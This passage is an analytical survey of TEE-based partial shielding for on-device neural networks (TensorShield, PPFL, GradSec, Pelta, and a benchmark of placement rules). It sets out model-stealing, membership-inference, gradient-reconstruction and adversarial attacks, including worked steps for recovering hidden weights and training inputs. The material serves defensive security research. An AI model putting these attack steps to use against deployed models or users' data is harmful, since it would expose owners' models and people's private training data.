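TensorShield handles each critical tensor in one of two ways. It either computes with the tensor inside the TEE, or disguises the tensor's weights in advance, has the GPU compute with them, and recovers the true result in the TEE. It measures both options and picks the faster one. On a phone or a development board, the CPU in the TEE can be faster than the GPU for small computations, because sending data to the GPU and recovering the true result also take time.

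The table gives the time for one ResNet18 inference on the HiKey 960. Occlumency runs the whole model inside the TEE. GroupCover keeps only the non-linear steps there and disguises every layer that has weights.

| Data set (image size) | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield | Where TensorShield ran the critical tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32) | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s | Inside the TEE |
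| STL-10 (128 × 128) | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s | On the GPU, disguised |
| Tiny ImageNet (224 × 224) | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s | On the GPU, disguised |

Sun and colleagues enlarged the board's secure memory to 64 MB, from the 16 MB that Mo and colleagues had on the same board. The 8% of ResNet18's weights that TensorShield protects on CIFAR-100 would take up about 3.6 MB, so they would also fit in 16 MB, though the activations and code need room too.

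### Results

The evaluation covered MobileNetV2, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On average, surrogates built against TensorShield were 1.03 times as accurate as those built against a fully shielded model, and membership inference did equally well against both (a ratio of 1.00).

TensorShield cut stealing accuracy by 28.54% on average and membership accuracy by 23.15% compared with methods that choose layers by depth: DarkneTZ, which shields the last layers, and Serdab, which shields the first. The clearest case of depth-based shielding falling short is ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where shielding four deep layers hid more than 85% of the weights and still failed to protect the model. The last layers hold so many weights that an owner can shield most of the network and still expose what a thief needs. For simple models, though, Sun and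 colleagues found that shielding only the final classifier was often enough to defend against membership inference.

The attention term and the averaging also reduced the number of weights that needed protection. Sun and colleagues ranked the tensors by ElasticTrainer's score and protected them in that order until stealing accuracy reached the same target. TensorShield needed to protect 70.32% fewer weights on average, a difference of 17.62 percentage points. This implies that ElasticTrainer protected about a quarter of the weights and TensorShield about 7%. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, TensorShield left out five tensors that ElasticTrainer had selected, three because the public model had equivalents and two because they were very large.

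On the HiKey 960, TensorShield ran on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency and 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover. Its advantage is greater for larger networks. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 16.89 times as fast as Occlumency for VGG16 but only 1.66 times as fast for MobileNetV2. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, where TensorShield ran without a GPU, it was on average 2.11 times as fast as Occlumency and 1.74 times as fast as GroupCover.

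### How far the comparison with full shielding goes

A membership ratio of 1.00 means that TensorShield leaks no more than a fully shielded model, which may still leak a lot. The ResNet18 victim was only 60.72% accurate on CIFAR-100's test images. If it classified nearly all of its training images correctly, the gap attack would be about 70% accurate against either TensorShield or full shielding. Sun and colleagues accept this limit and don't try to stop leaks through the labels.

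The stealing ratio of 1.03 mainly shows that TensorShield's selection procedure worked as designed. The procedure was set to stop when a simulated thief came within 1% of the whole-model baseline, and the evaluation then used the same kind of thief. Both thieves used Knockoff Nets, a standard stealing method, with few queries. A thief who trained the copy differently might extract more from the exposed 92% of the weights. A thief with more queries would also do better against full shielding, but the evaluation doesn't test whether TensorShield would stay close to that baseline. An owner could rerun the selection with a stronger simulated thief, but would probably have to protect more tensors.

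### Solving for an isolated tensor

A different attack needs no training. TensorShield masks an activation only if it reveals membership, but an unmasked activation can also reveal weights. An attacker who sees a shielded convolution's input and output can write linear equations for its hidden weights, as with SOTER's isolated layers.

In the CIFAR-100 timing test, TensorShield ran the critical tensors inside the TEE and masked nothing. If one of them is a convolution with 128 input maps, 3 × 3 filters and 8 × 8 output maps, each filter has 1,152 unknown weights. Each image gives 64 equations per filter, one for each output position, so in principle 18 images would be enough to recover the weights. If the TEE also computed the ReLU, only positive outputs would give equations, and the attacker might need about twice as many images. Some networks also rescale each output map, which adds two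 unknowns per filter. The threat model allows 500 queries on CIFAR-100, so the attacker could use many more images if the equations were badly conditioned.

Sun and colleagues did not test this attack. A run of neighbouring critical tensors would resist it better, but a rule that picks tensors one by one from both shallow and deep parts of the network will tend to leave some with exposed neighbours on both sides. Masking the activations around those tensors would remove this weakness but lose part of the time that selective masking saves.

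### Attacks on disguised weights

The simulated thief copies only the tensors that TensorShield leaves unprotected, so the selection assumes that a disguised tensor on the GPU is as safe as a hidden one. This assumption is valid only if nobody can undo the disguise. Sun and colleagues found in their own tests that some disguises are weak, because they could use the public model to decode ShadowNet, an earlier system that applies a fixed transformation to every layer.

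Adding a fresh random number to every weight would hide the weights perfectly, but Zhou and colleagues explain that this is useless in practice because undoing it inside the TEE takes as much computation as the layer itself. Practical schemes use changes that take little computation to undo. They shuffle or rescale the columns of a weight matrix, alter a small number of entries, or add a matrix with so few independent columns that the TEE can multiply by it quickly.

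Each of these leaves traces, such as the surviving directions that ArrowMatch exploits. *Game of Arrows*, which introduced ArrowMatch, also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak. Zhou and colleagues then broke it with an attack called Collapse, which collects several disguised versions of the same weights, lines up the shuffled columns, works out the added matrix and corrects the remaining errors by fine-tuning on a small set of labelled answers. Collapse produced accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and by two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO.

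Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four transformer models but no convolutional networks, and they did not name TensorShield among the schemes they broke. Collapse also relies on disguises that change over time, while TensorShield prepares its disguise offline and may expose only one version. The attack may therefore not work on TensorShield, but it is still a reason to consider a disguised tensor less safe than one inside the TEE.

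Disguising only the important weights can also draw attention to them. *DistShield* (Song, Xiong and Sun, 2026) found that when a scheme disguises critical parameters and keeps the keys in the TEE, the altered weights form unusual clusters. Its attack used these clusters to recover over 97% of a model's performance, with no queries and no training. *MirageNet* (2026) reports that clustering weights and comparing their directions with a public model's works especially well against partial disguises. An attacker who finds the altered weights can treat them as missing or try to undo the change. Finding them helps little when a whole tensor is disguised, because comparison with the public model already shows which tensors are unreadable. The clusters matter more when only part of a tensor is disguised, as may happen after TensorShield's final trimming step.

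### Replication and extension since 2025

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of TensorShield's results or an attack on it. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues lists TensorShield among defences against model stealing, but none of the representative attacks in its table target TensorShield. Saini and colleagues cite the system but attack others. Sun and colleagues have released their code, so outsiders could test the system. The most useful test would give the attacker unmasked activations and more queries.

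The published results also cover only convolutional networks. Sun and colleagues justify this with a survey of 16,500 popular Android apps. Among the apps that used deep learning, 87.7% of the models were convolutional. They leave language models to future work. *AegisGuard* applies a similar principle to large models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the public weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The adapters hold everything the model has learned from the owner's data, so a common defence puts all of them in the TEE, which requires constant traffic with the GPU. AegisGuard measures how much each adapter would help a thief, shields the sensitive ones and leaves the others on the GPU.

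## Shielding layers while a model trains on the device

The rules described so far protect a network whose weights no longer change. When a device also trains the network, software on the untrusted side can read gradients as well as activations, and it can compare the weights from one step to the next. This problem was mild in DarkneTZ, which fine-tuned a network on a single phone. It is worse in federated learning, where many devices train one network together, because what each device learns goes to a server and from there to all the other devices.

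In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current network to a group of devices, known as clients. Each client trains the network on its own data and sends back an update, either the gradients or the changed weights. The server averages the updates to produce a new network and begins the next round. The main advantage of this method is that users' photographs and messages stay on their phones, but the updates still contain some information about them.

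### How gradients reveal training data

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, which introduces a system called GradSec, describes two ways to obtain a layer's gradient. An attacker can follow the backward pass as the device computes it, or take the layer's weights before and after a step and solve the update rule:

∂ℒ/∂wˡ = (wˡ before − wˡ after) / η

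Hiding the gradient achieves nothing if the weights are visible both before and after an update. For each shielded layer, GradSec's TEE holds the weights, the layer's input, its output before the non-linear function, and the error signal from the layer above.

A fully connected layer's gradient can reveal the layer's input exactly. Suppose a two-class network trains on one image, the last layer's input is (2, 1), the predicted probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the second class is correct. The error is the probabilities minus the correct answer (0, 1), or (0.7, −0.7). The bias gradient equals this error, and the weight gradient is the error multiplied by the input, with rows (1.4, 0.7) and (−1.4, −0.7). Dividing the first row by the first bias gradient, 0.7, recovers (2, 1), and the negative bias gradient shows that the second class is correct. *Gradient Leakage Defense with Key-Lock Module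 for Federated Learning* (2023) gives the general result, which needs no gradients from other layers. With several images in a batch, the division returns a mixture of the layer's inputs for those images.

To reconstruct a training image, an attacker can also start from random pixels x′ and adjust them until they produce the observed gradient G:

x′ = argminₓ ‖g(x) − G‖²

where g(x) is the gradient that the network would produce for image x. Attackers can also train a classifier on gradients, either for membership inference or for property inference, which looks for a characteristic of a client's data that has nothing to do with the task, such as the gender of the people in the photographs.

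Observers in different places see different gradients. The server receives each client's update separately, so it is in the best position to reconstruct images. Another client receives only the averaged network, but it can subtract one round's version from the next to get all participants' combined update. Malicious software on a client's phone can watch every step of that client's training. It reads the gradients before the phone encrypts them, so encryption that hides individual updates from the server does not stop it.

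### PPFL: training one layer at a time

Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021), in *PPFL*, argue that hiding only the most sensitive layers is not enough in federated learning, because clients see many versions of the network. Their system hides every layer while it is changing, without ever needing room for the whole network in the TEE. It trains the network from the bottom up:

1. The server creates the first layer's weights inside its own TEE and sends them, encrypted, to clients with enough secure memory.
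2. Each client attaches a small temporary classifier to the layer and trains both inside its TEE, then returns the layer's weights in encrypted form.
3. The server averages the clients' versions inside its TEE and repeats the process until the layer stops improving.
4. The server publishes the finished layer, which stays fixed from then on and runs outside the TEE. Training moves on to the next layer.

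PPFL freezes the earlier layers, so no gradient has to leave the TEE. Only one version of each layer becomes public, so an attacker can't subtract successive versions to estimate the gradients. After training, PPFL can keep the last layer inside the clients' TEEs to hinder membership inference.

The tests simulated 100 clients, ten active in each round, training small networks on CIFAR-10. Against ordinary federated learning, property inference reached an AUC of 0.93 on AlexNet, where 0.5 is guessing. Membership inference reached 87.4% precision, and the reconstructed images were close to the originals. Against PPFL, both inference attacks did about as well as guessing, and the reconstructed images were noise.

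The reconstruction and property results follow almost directly from the design, because those attacks need gradients that PPFL never releases. The membership result is weaker because, as with DarkneTZ, the attack used only the exposed earlier layers, and a device that returns a predicted class is still open to the gap attack.

The number of training rounds PPFL needs depends heavily on the neural network. Mo and colleagues ran ordinary federated learning for 150 rounds and counted how many rounds PPFL needed to reach the same accuracy. Each client had images from either all ten classes or only two.

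| Network | Classes per client | Accuracy to match | Rounds needed | Data sent, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 10 | 98.93% | 56 | 0.38× |
| LeNet | 2 | 97.06% | Not reached | – |
| AlexNet | 10 | 68.50% | 97 | 0.63× |
| AlexNet | 2 | 49.49% | 79 | 0.53× |
| VGG9 | 10 | 63.09% | 171 | 2.87× |
| VGG9 | 2 | 46.70% | 36 | 0.60× |

The PPFL paper's headline traffic figure, 1.002 times that of ordinary training, is the average of the five cases that reached the target accuracy. PPFL often needed fewer rounds because the targets were low enough to meet with one or two trained layers and a classifier on top. Training the remaining layers did not always help. When each client had only two classes, VGG9's accuracy fell from about 55% after the second layer to 38.35% at the end.

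The paper reports that PPFL uses up to 15% more CPU time and 21% more energy on the client than layer-by-layer training outside a TEE. These figures exclude the overhead of training in stages, during which the device repeatedly runs the finished layers. Running one round of every stage took 3.8 times as long as one ordinary round for AlexNet and 7.6 times as long for VGG9. Training two layers at a time reduced VGG9's traffic from 2.87 to 1.07 times the ordinary amount.

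Starting from a public model reduces the overhead further. Mo and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only new fully connected layers inside the TEE, which added at most about 7% to CPU time. The frozen layers are not updated with private gradients, so they reveal nothing about the clients' data. In this form, PPFL shields the last layers, as DarkneTZ does, but it does so because only those layers are trained on private data.

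### GradSec: separate layers and a moving window

GradSec trains the whole network at once and shields only some layers. In static mode, the server picks these layers in advance, and they need not be adjacent. In dynamic mode, a window of adjacent layers moves through the network, and the server sets the share of rounds the window spends in each position.

The main tests used a version of LeNet-5 with four convolutional layers (L1 to L4) and one fully connected layer (L5), on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The attacker saw the gradients of the exposed layers. The table shows the added training time and peak secure memory for each choice of shielded layers.

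| Attack | Layers in the TEE | Result without shielding | Result with shielding | Added training time | Secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | L2 | Close copy | Blurred image | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Membership inference | L5 | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.85 | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Property inference | L2 to L5 | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.85 | 266% | 1.84 MB |
| Property inference | Moving pair | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.78 | 58% | 1.69 MB |

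DarkneTZ shields only consecutive layers, so protecting both L2 and L5 would mean shielding L2 through L5, four of the network's five layers. GradSec can shield L2 and L5 alone. This used 31% less secure memory than shielding all four layers but cut training time by only about 8%, because allocating memory for L5 took most of the time that shielding added in both cases. The saving should be larger in a deep network with many more layers between the two shielded ones.

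Property inference is harder to stop because the information it uses is spread through the network. Shielding any single layer left the attack's AUC at 0.99, as did shielding L3 and L4 together. With only L1 exposed, the AUC was still 0.85. A shielded block can cover the layers that reconstruction or membership inference relies on most, but no placement of the block is enough to stop property inference.

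The moving window appears to do better, but the result probably overstates its protection. In the best setting, the window covered L3 and L4 in 60% of rounds, and the static test gave an AUC of 0.99 with those same two layers hidden. An attacker on the device knows which layers are missing, so they could train a separate classifier for rounds when L3 and L4 are hidden and attack only then. GradSec's simulated attacker used a single classifier for all rounds and filled each gap with an average value.

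Moving the window also weakens the secrecy of the weights. If a layer is hidden in one round but exposed in the rounds before and after, an attacker can subtract the two visible versions to get the sum of the updates in between. That sum still includes the hidden round's gradient, though mixed with other updates.

A more basic problem with the reconstruction defence is that shielding only L2 leaves L1 outside the TEE, and L1's input is the training image itself. GradSec assumes an attacker with full control of the device's ordinary software, who could read the image from memory more easily than reconstruct it. GradSec keeps the training data in encrypted storage, but the device has to decrypt each image before L1 can use it. Hiding L2 helps against someone who sees only gradients, but protecting images on a compromised phone would also require shielding L1 and enough later layers to prevent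 inversion from activations.

The reconstruction attack failed on AlexNet even without shielding, so the evidence for shielding L2 comes only from LeNet-5. Shielding all three of AlexNet's fully connected layers lowered the AUC of membership inference from 0.79 to 0.59, and shielding only the first of them, L6, reportedly lowered it to 0.56. The 0.56 figure assumes an attacker who uses the other two fully connected layers. An attacker who used the convolutional layers instead would get 0.59, because those layers are exposed in both cases.

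### Measuring leakage layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020) measured how much each layer's gradient reveals about a private property, rather than testing one shield at a time. They trained AlexNet, VGG11 and a fully connected network on three collections of face photographs to recognise gender or glasses, and repeated each trial 20 times.

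Their main measure is usable information, which depends on what a given type of attacker can extract. For a property p and the gradient gˡ of layer l, it is

leakage(l) = average of −log₂ f(p) − average of −log₂ f(p | gˡ)

where f is the best prediction available to that type of attacker, first without the gradient and then with it. If half of the cases have the property, guessing costs 1 bit per case. If the gradient lets the attacker give the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time, the cost falls to 0.15 bits, so the layer leaks 0.85 bits.

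Ordinary Shannon information about an image can't increase from layer to layer, but usable information can, because later layers may encode the same facts in a form that is easier to extract. Gradients are harder to analyze because each one combines the activation from the layer below with the error from the layer above. The first fully connected layer leaked the most in all three networks. This was the fourth layer in AlexNet, the ninth or tenth in VGG11 and the first in the fully connected network. The same layer stood out in VGG11 when the attack targeted age, gender or hair. A second measure, based on how sensitive the gradients are to the network's output, gave a similar pattern without assuming a particular attacker.

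*Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2021) found that fully connected layers usually leak the most about the original images too. This larger study by the same group used six datasets and four networks. Its finding conflicts with GradSec's advice to protect the early convolutions against reconstruction, but it fits the calculation above, in which the activation entering a fully connected layer can be recovered from that layer's gradient. An attacker who has that activation and the exposed convolutions can try the inversion methods that worked on activations. The study also found that training for more epochs did little to reduce leakage, whereas combining gradients reduced it significantly.

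These rankings show which layer an attacker would target first, but not how much hiding that layer would help. As GradSec's property test illustrates, one layer may leak more than the others, yet hiding it changes almost nothing if the rest still reveal the property.

### Pelta: hiding the gradient of the input

Federated learning gives every client a copy of the network, so a malicious client can use its copy to prepare attacks on the others. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes a client that uses its copy to design stickers, then puts them on real road signs so that other clients' vehicles misread the signs. In a review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, which excludes training,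 about a third of the attack papers on networks running on devices cover adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addresses them.

To make such an input efficiently, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

∇ₓℒ = Jᵀδ

Here δ is the gradient at the output of the first few layers, and J describes how that output changes when the pixels change. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) puts the first layers in the TEE to hide J, though the attacker can still compute δ. Hiding a middle layer would not work, because the device has to pass correct gradients back to earlier layers, where the attacker could read them. If the first step is a multiplication by W, then J equals W, so the TEE must also hide those weights.

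The test used an ensemble of two image classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT-L/16) and a convolutional network (BiT), with one chosen at random for each image. Pelta shielded 0.35% of ViT-L/16 and 0.004% of BiT, using up to 28.96 MB of secure memory for both, nearly twice the total secure memory on the HiKey 960 board. The attack altered each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in ten steps. The table shows the percentage that each network still classified correctly.

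| Shielded network | ViT-L/16 | BiT | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| ViT-L/16 only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| BiT only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Shielding only one network shifted the attack to the other, which then performed worse than it did with no shielding. With both shielded, the attack did about as much damage as random noise.

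However, this attacker tried only a crude replacement for J, using random weights to stretch δ back to the size of the image. Earlier work on defences that hide gradients showed that attackers can often train a stand-in for the hidden part and differentiate through it. Queyrut and colleagues argue that clients lack the time and computing power to do this before the next version of the network arrives. They concede that an attacker might take the first layers from a similar public model, and suggest that owners train their own.

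An attacker may also be able to solve for Pelta's hidden weights, as with SOTER's isolated layers. In the vision transformer, the shielded part multiplies each 16-by-16 patch by a weight matrix and adds a constant for its position. The result has to leave the TEE for the next layer, and the attacker chooses the images. Subtracting the results for two images removes the constants and leaves linear equations in the 768 unknown weights behind each output number. A 224-by-224 image has 196 patches, so five images would be enough in principle. Queyrut and colleagues did not test this, and BiT's pooling step would make the calculation harder. Pelta also does not protect against attacks that use only the network's answers.

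### Why training calls for different layers

Most schemes for finished networks are meant to keep the device's user from copying the model. In federated learning, users receive the model by design, and the secret is the other clients' data. Whether a layer's gradients come from private data therefore matters more than how far the layer differs from a public model. A large fully connected layer near the output may be easy for a thief to retrain and still reveal a good deal about the images in the last batch.

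When an attack works both during training and on a finished network, the recommended layers are often similar. For finished networks, systems that hide a user's photograph shield the first layers, and during training GradSec protects an early convolution against reconstruction. Defenses against membership inference shield the last layers in both settings. None of the schemes for finished networks described here addresses property inference, which relies on many successive versions of the weights that a finished network doesn't produce. This is why PPFL hides whichever layer is changing.

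How well a design protects training data depends on the attacker's location as well as the type of attack. PPFL's TEE hides clients' updates from the server's owner and from other clients, but the training images pass through the frozen layers on the untrusted side of the client's phone, where malware could read them. PPFL is therefore strong against outsiders but weak against a compromised client, which is the adversary GradSec is designed to stop.

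All three systems also assume that clients follow the training procedure. A client that trains on mislabelled images or sends back an altered update can damage the shared network without reading anything secret. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024) notes that PPFL, GradSec and Pelta do not use the TEE to prevent this poisoning. Preventing it requires evidence that the client ran the agreed training code on genuine data, which no choice of shielded layers can provide.

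## What an attacker rebuilds from the exposed layers

An attacker can always collect the answers an on-device classifier gives its user and train a copy on them. Partial shielding works as intended if the exposed layers add little to what those answers already reveal. Zhang and colleagues found that most designs rely on this assumption, but they doubted it because an attacker can also download the public model the victim model was built from. Their benchmark, released as a preprint in 2023 and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, tested the main designs against such an attacker.

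For model stealing, the assumption failed under all four placement rules tested. With a few hundred queries, the attacker could usually build a copy nearly as accurate as the victim model. The evidence on membership inference is weaker than it appears from the published figures, because an attacker who uses only the labels can do much of the same damage.

### The attack step by step

The device returns only class labels, and the benchmark allows fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-100, or about five per class.

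1. The attacker works out the victim's architecture from the exposed part and the device's answers, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. The attacker copies every exposed weight into the matching place in the public model. The places that belong to the shielded part keep their public values.
3. The attacker sends images to the device, records the predicted classes and trains the patched model on them. This produces the surrogate model.
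4. For membership inference, the attacker runs a record through the surrogate and reads its confidence scores, which the real device would hide. A second classifier judges from these scores whether the record was in the victim's training data.

The attacker trains the classifier in step 4 on separate data where they know which records are members. The method relies on the copied weights carrying membership information from the victim to the surrogate.

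An attacker facing a fully shielded model takes the same steps but cannot do step 2. The difference between the two results therefore measures how much the exposed weights help the attacker.

### The four rules at their recommended settings

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15 systems published between 2018 and 2023 and chose one to represent each design family, using the settings from its own paper. They tested AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and UTKFace, a collection of about 22,000 face photographs that they sorted into four racial categories. For each of the 12 pairs of network and dataset, they divided the attack's accuracy by its accuracy against a fully shielded model, then averaged the ratios.

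| Rule | Shielded part | Stealing accuracy, relative to full shielding | Membership accuracy, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| First layers (Serdab) | First four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Last layers (DarkneTZ) | Last classification layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| Largest weights (Magnitude) | Largest 1% of weights, and the ReLUs | 3.91× | 1.25× |
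| Random layers (SOTER) | 20% of layers | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| Full shielding | Everything | 1.00× | 1.00× |

Against model stealing, all four rules performed much closer to no shielding than to full shielding. A fifth design, ShadowNet, did no better than no shielding, but it relies on disguising the exposed weights, and how well that disguise works is a separate question. Even if an owner could have picked the best of the five designs for each case after seeing the results, the stolen copies would have been 3.54 times as accurate on average as copies of a fully shielded model.

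The ratios are hard to compare across data sets because their baselines differ. On UTKFace, the attacker's copy was 45% to 49% accurate even under full shielding, so the ratio could not rise much above two. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the copy made under full shielding was only 10.93% accurate, and the ratio for no shielding was 6.7. The averages therefore depend heavily on the cases with low baselines.

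### ResNet18 on CIFAR-100

A better measure is how far each rule lets the attacker climb from full shielding to no shielding:

share = (accuracy under the rule − accuracy with full shielding) / (accuracy with no shielding − accuracy with full shielding)

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the gap runs from 15.41% to 81.63%, or 66.22 points. With the last layer shielded, the attacker's copy was 70.11% accurate. That is 54.70 points above the low end, or 83% of the gap.

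| Shielded part | Copy's accuracy | Share of the gap | Copy agrees with the victim | Membership accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.63% | 100% | 95.40% | 82.75% |
| First four layers | 78.01% | 95% | 88.49% | 82.92% |
| Last layer | 70.11% | 83% | 75.72% | 81.10% |
| Largest 1% of weights | 74.84% | 90% | 81.29% | 67.55% |
| Random 20% of layers | 79.28% | 96% | 86.92% | 76.31% |
| Everything | 15.41% | 0% | 15.49% | 50.00% |

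The agreement column, from the appendix to the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, counts the test images on which the copy and the victim predict the same class, including those the victim gets wrong. A high figure means that the attacker has copied the victim's particular behaviour as well as its accuracy, which helps in attacking the victim. The researchers used the copies to make images with small, misleading changes. These images fooled the victim 99.68% of the time when only the last layer was shielded, and 25.98% of the time with full shielding.

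The pattern is similar in the other cases. Averaged over all 12 cases, the shares are about 90% for the first layers, 90% for the last layer, 85% for the largest weights and 79% for random layers.

SOTER's lower average comes mostly from two AlexNet cases. The copy was 37.60% accurate on STL-10, compared with 76.55% without shielding, and 58.86% accurate on UTKFace, compared with 90.01%. Excluding those two cases, SOTER's average share is 89%. AlexNet has few layers, so hiding an important one at random can make the copy much less accurate, but an owner cannot count on the random selection to include one.

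### Why a shielded last layer is easy to replace

In the ResNet18 example, the last layer has 512 inputs and 100 outputs, so it holds 51,300 weights and biases, less than half a percent of the network's total. The exposed layers contain everything else the owner's training produced.

Liu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who sees a shielded layer's inputs and outputs can train a substitute for it. Their defence lets data flow only into the TEE. That would hide a middle layer's output, but the last layer's output has to reach the user.

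A few answers are enough. For example, suppose a network has two classes and its shielded last layer has the weight rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

1. The attacker runs four images through the exposed layers and gets the activations (3, 1), (4, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 4).
2. The device puts the first two images in the first class and the other two in the second.
3. The attacker averages the activations for each class, which gives (3.5, 1) and (0.5, 3.5).
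4. For a new image, the attacker computes the activation and picks the class with the nearer average.

For the activation (2.5, 1.5), the hidden layer computes scores of 3.5 and 0.5, so the victim and the attacker's rule both predict the first class. For (2, 2.1), the hidden scores are 1.9 and 2.2, so the victim predicts the second class, but the attacker's rule predicts the first. They disagree only near the boundary between the classes, where more answers would improve the attacker's rule.

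The attacker can do without the hidden weights because fine-tuning has already trained the earlier layers to separate the classes. The last layer only has to distinguish the resulting groups, which the benchmark's surrogate training learns to do with gradient steps.

If this explanation is right, a last layer with many classes should be harder to replace, because the same number of answers has to cover more groups. The benchmark results fit this. On STL-10, which has ten classes, the attacker still gained 98% or 99% of the gap for all three networks when the last layer was shielded. On CIFAR-100 the attacker gained 67% for AlexNet, 83% for ResNet18 and 85% for VGG16. Shielding the last layer protected all three CIFAR-100 models better than the other placement rules did, and the same was true of two more networks in the preprint's appendix. A classifier with thousands of classes might be even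 harder to replace for an attacker with so few queries.

The public model contributes little to this attack. The attacker takes all the earlier layers from the victim and can't use the public model's last layer, because it sorts images into other classes. A developer who shields only the last layer is therefore open to the same attack even if they trained the network from scratch.

The other rules depend more on what an attacker can copy from the public model. Copying its first four layers worked well for ResNet18 because fine-tuning tends to change early layers little. The same is true of the largest weights and most randomly chosen layers. If the network had been trained from scratch, an attacker would have to start the shielded weights at random values and train them.

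### Membership inference with the rebuilt model

The benchmark's 81.10% for ResNet18 with a shielded last layer contradicts DarkneTZ's privacy test, in which the attack barely beat guessing. DarkneTZ's attacker had only the exposed layers' activations, while the benchmark's attacker first trained a replacement for the last layer and then read the confidence scores from the complete copy.

The appendix also gives evidence that the membership information comes from the exposed layers, which carry the victim's overfitting into the surrogate. The surrogate built with the last layer shielded classified the victim's training images 41.29 percentage points more accurately than its test images, compared with a gap of 38.87 points for the victim itself. A surrogate built from only the public model and the victim's answers showed no gap.

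Less accurate surrogates leaked less membership information. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the surrogate built with the last layer shielded was only 41.57% accurate, and membership inference accuracy fell from 78.32% to 63.27%, which is still much better than guessing.

### A membership baseline that is too low

The benchmark overstates how much of this leakage comes from the exposed layers, because its 50.00% figure for full shielding is too low. In that case, the attacker judges whether a record was in the training set from the scores of a surrogate that had no exposure to the victim's training images. They never query the device about the record, so they can only guess.

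The gap attack, which needs only the predicted class, does better. Zhang and colleagues trained separate victims for the membership test, on one part of each data set, and these overfitted badly. ResNet18 classified 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but only 61.69% of its test images. The gap attack on that network would be 69.2% accurate, even with every layer inside the TEE. (The 81.63% in the stealing test belongs to a different, better-trained network.)

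The appendix gives the training and test accuracy of every victim, so the same calculation is possible for all 12 cases.

| Attack | Average membership accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gap attack, labels only | 61.0% |
| Surrogate, random layers shielded | 58.0% |
| Surrogate, largest weights shielded | 62.3% |
| Surrogate, last layer shielded | 64.0% |
| Surrogate, first layers shielded | 67.0% |
| Surrogate, nothing shielded | 69.6% |

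On average, the exposed layers gave the attacker 1 to 6 points more than labels alone under three of the rules. Under SOTER, the surrogate attack did worse than the gap attack, which uses only labels. The gains were larger in the cases with the most overfitting. With the last layer shielded, the surrogate attack beat the gap attack by 12 points for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and by 14 points for VGG16.

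Choquette-Choo and colleagues' stronger label-only attack would probably narrow the difference further. Much of the membership problem therefore comes from overfitting, and shielding more layers would not remove it.

### How far the benchmark carries

The ranking of the four rules changed when the preprint's appendix repeated the test on ResNet34 and VGG19. The average stealing ratio was 3.76 for shielding the largest weights, 4.21 for the first layers, 4.79 for the last layer and 4.87 for random layers, against 5.01 for no shielding. SOTER, which shields random layers, went from the best of the four to the worst. Differences of a few tenths between rules in the main results are therefore no reason to prefer one over another.

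Three of the attacks on ResNet34 also produced poor copies. On CIFAR-10, the copy was 14.31% accurate when the largest weights were shielded, barely above the 12.07% for full shielding, and 30.88% accurate when the first layers were shielded. On UTKFace, shielding the largest weights left the copy 45.87% accurate, slightly below the baseline. The victim's weights and public weights may sometimes combine so badly that training on a few hundred labels cannot fix the copy.

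These cases are the benchmark's best evidence for partial shielding, but they may only show that this particular attack needed adjusting. An attacker can compare the copy's answers with the device's and, if the copy is poor, try training only the replaced layers or start again. The owner can't make this check without simulating the attack before release, as TensorShield does.

The query limit matters more. In *Amulet*, which describes a system that disguises a whole model, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that a malicious user can send the device any number of queries. That seems realistic for someone who owns the phone, though they still need suitable images. With enough answers, an attacker doesn't need the exposed weights, as the attack on full encryption in SEAL showed. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 30,000 queries, but only against full shielding and their own system, TEESlice.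 The ratios of around four would shrink for an attacker with more queries and images, because the baseline would rise.

The exposed weights mostly reduce the number of queries and images the attacker needs. This helps most when queries are scarce, for example because the TEE limits them. Exposing most of the network therefore removes much of the protection that a query limit would provide.

All five networks in the benchmark are image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each victim from a public model that the attacker also had. The results are weak evidence about networks whose original public model is unknown to the attacker, except under the last-layer rule, where the attacker hardly needs that model.

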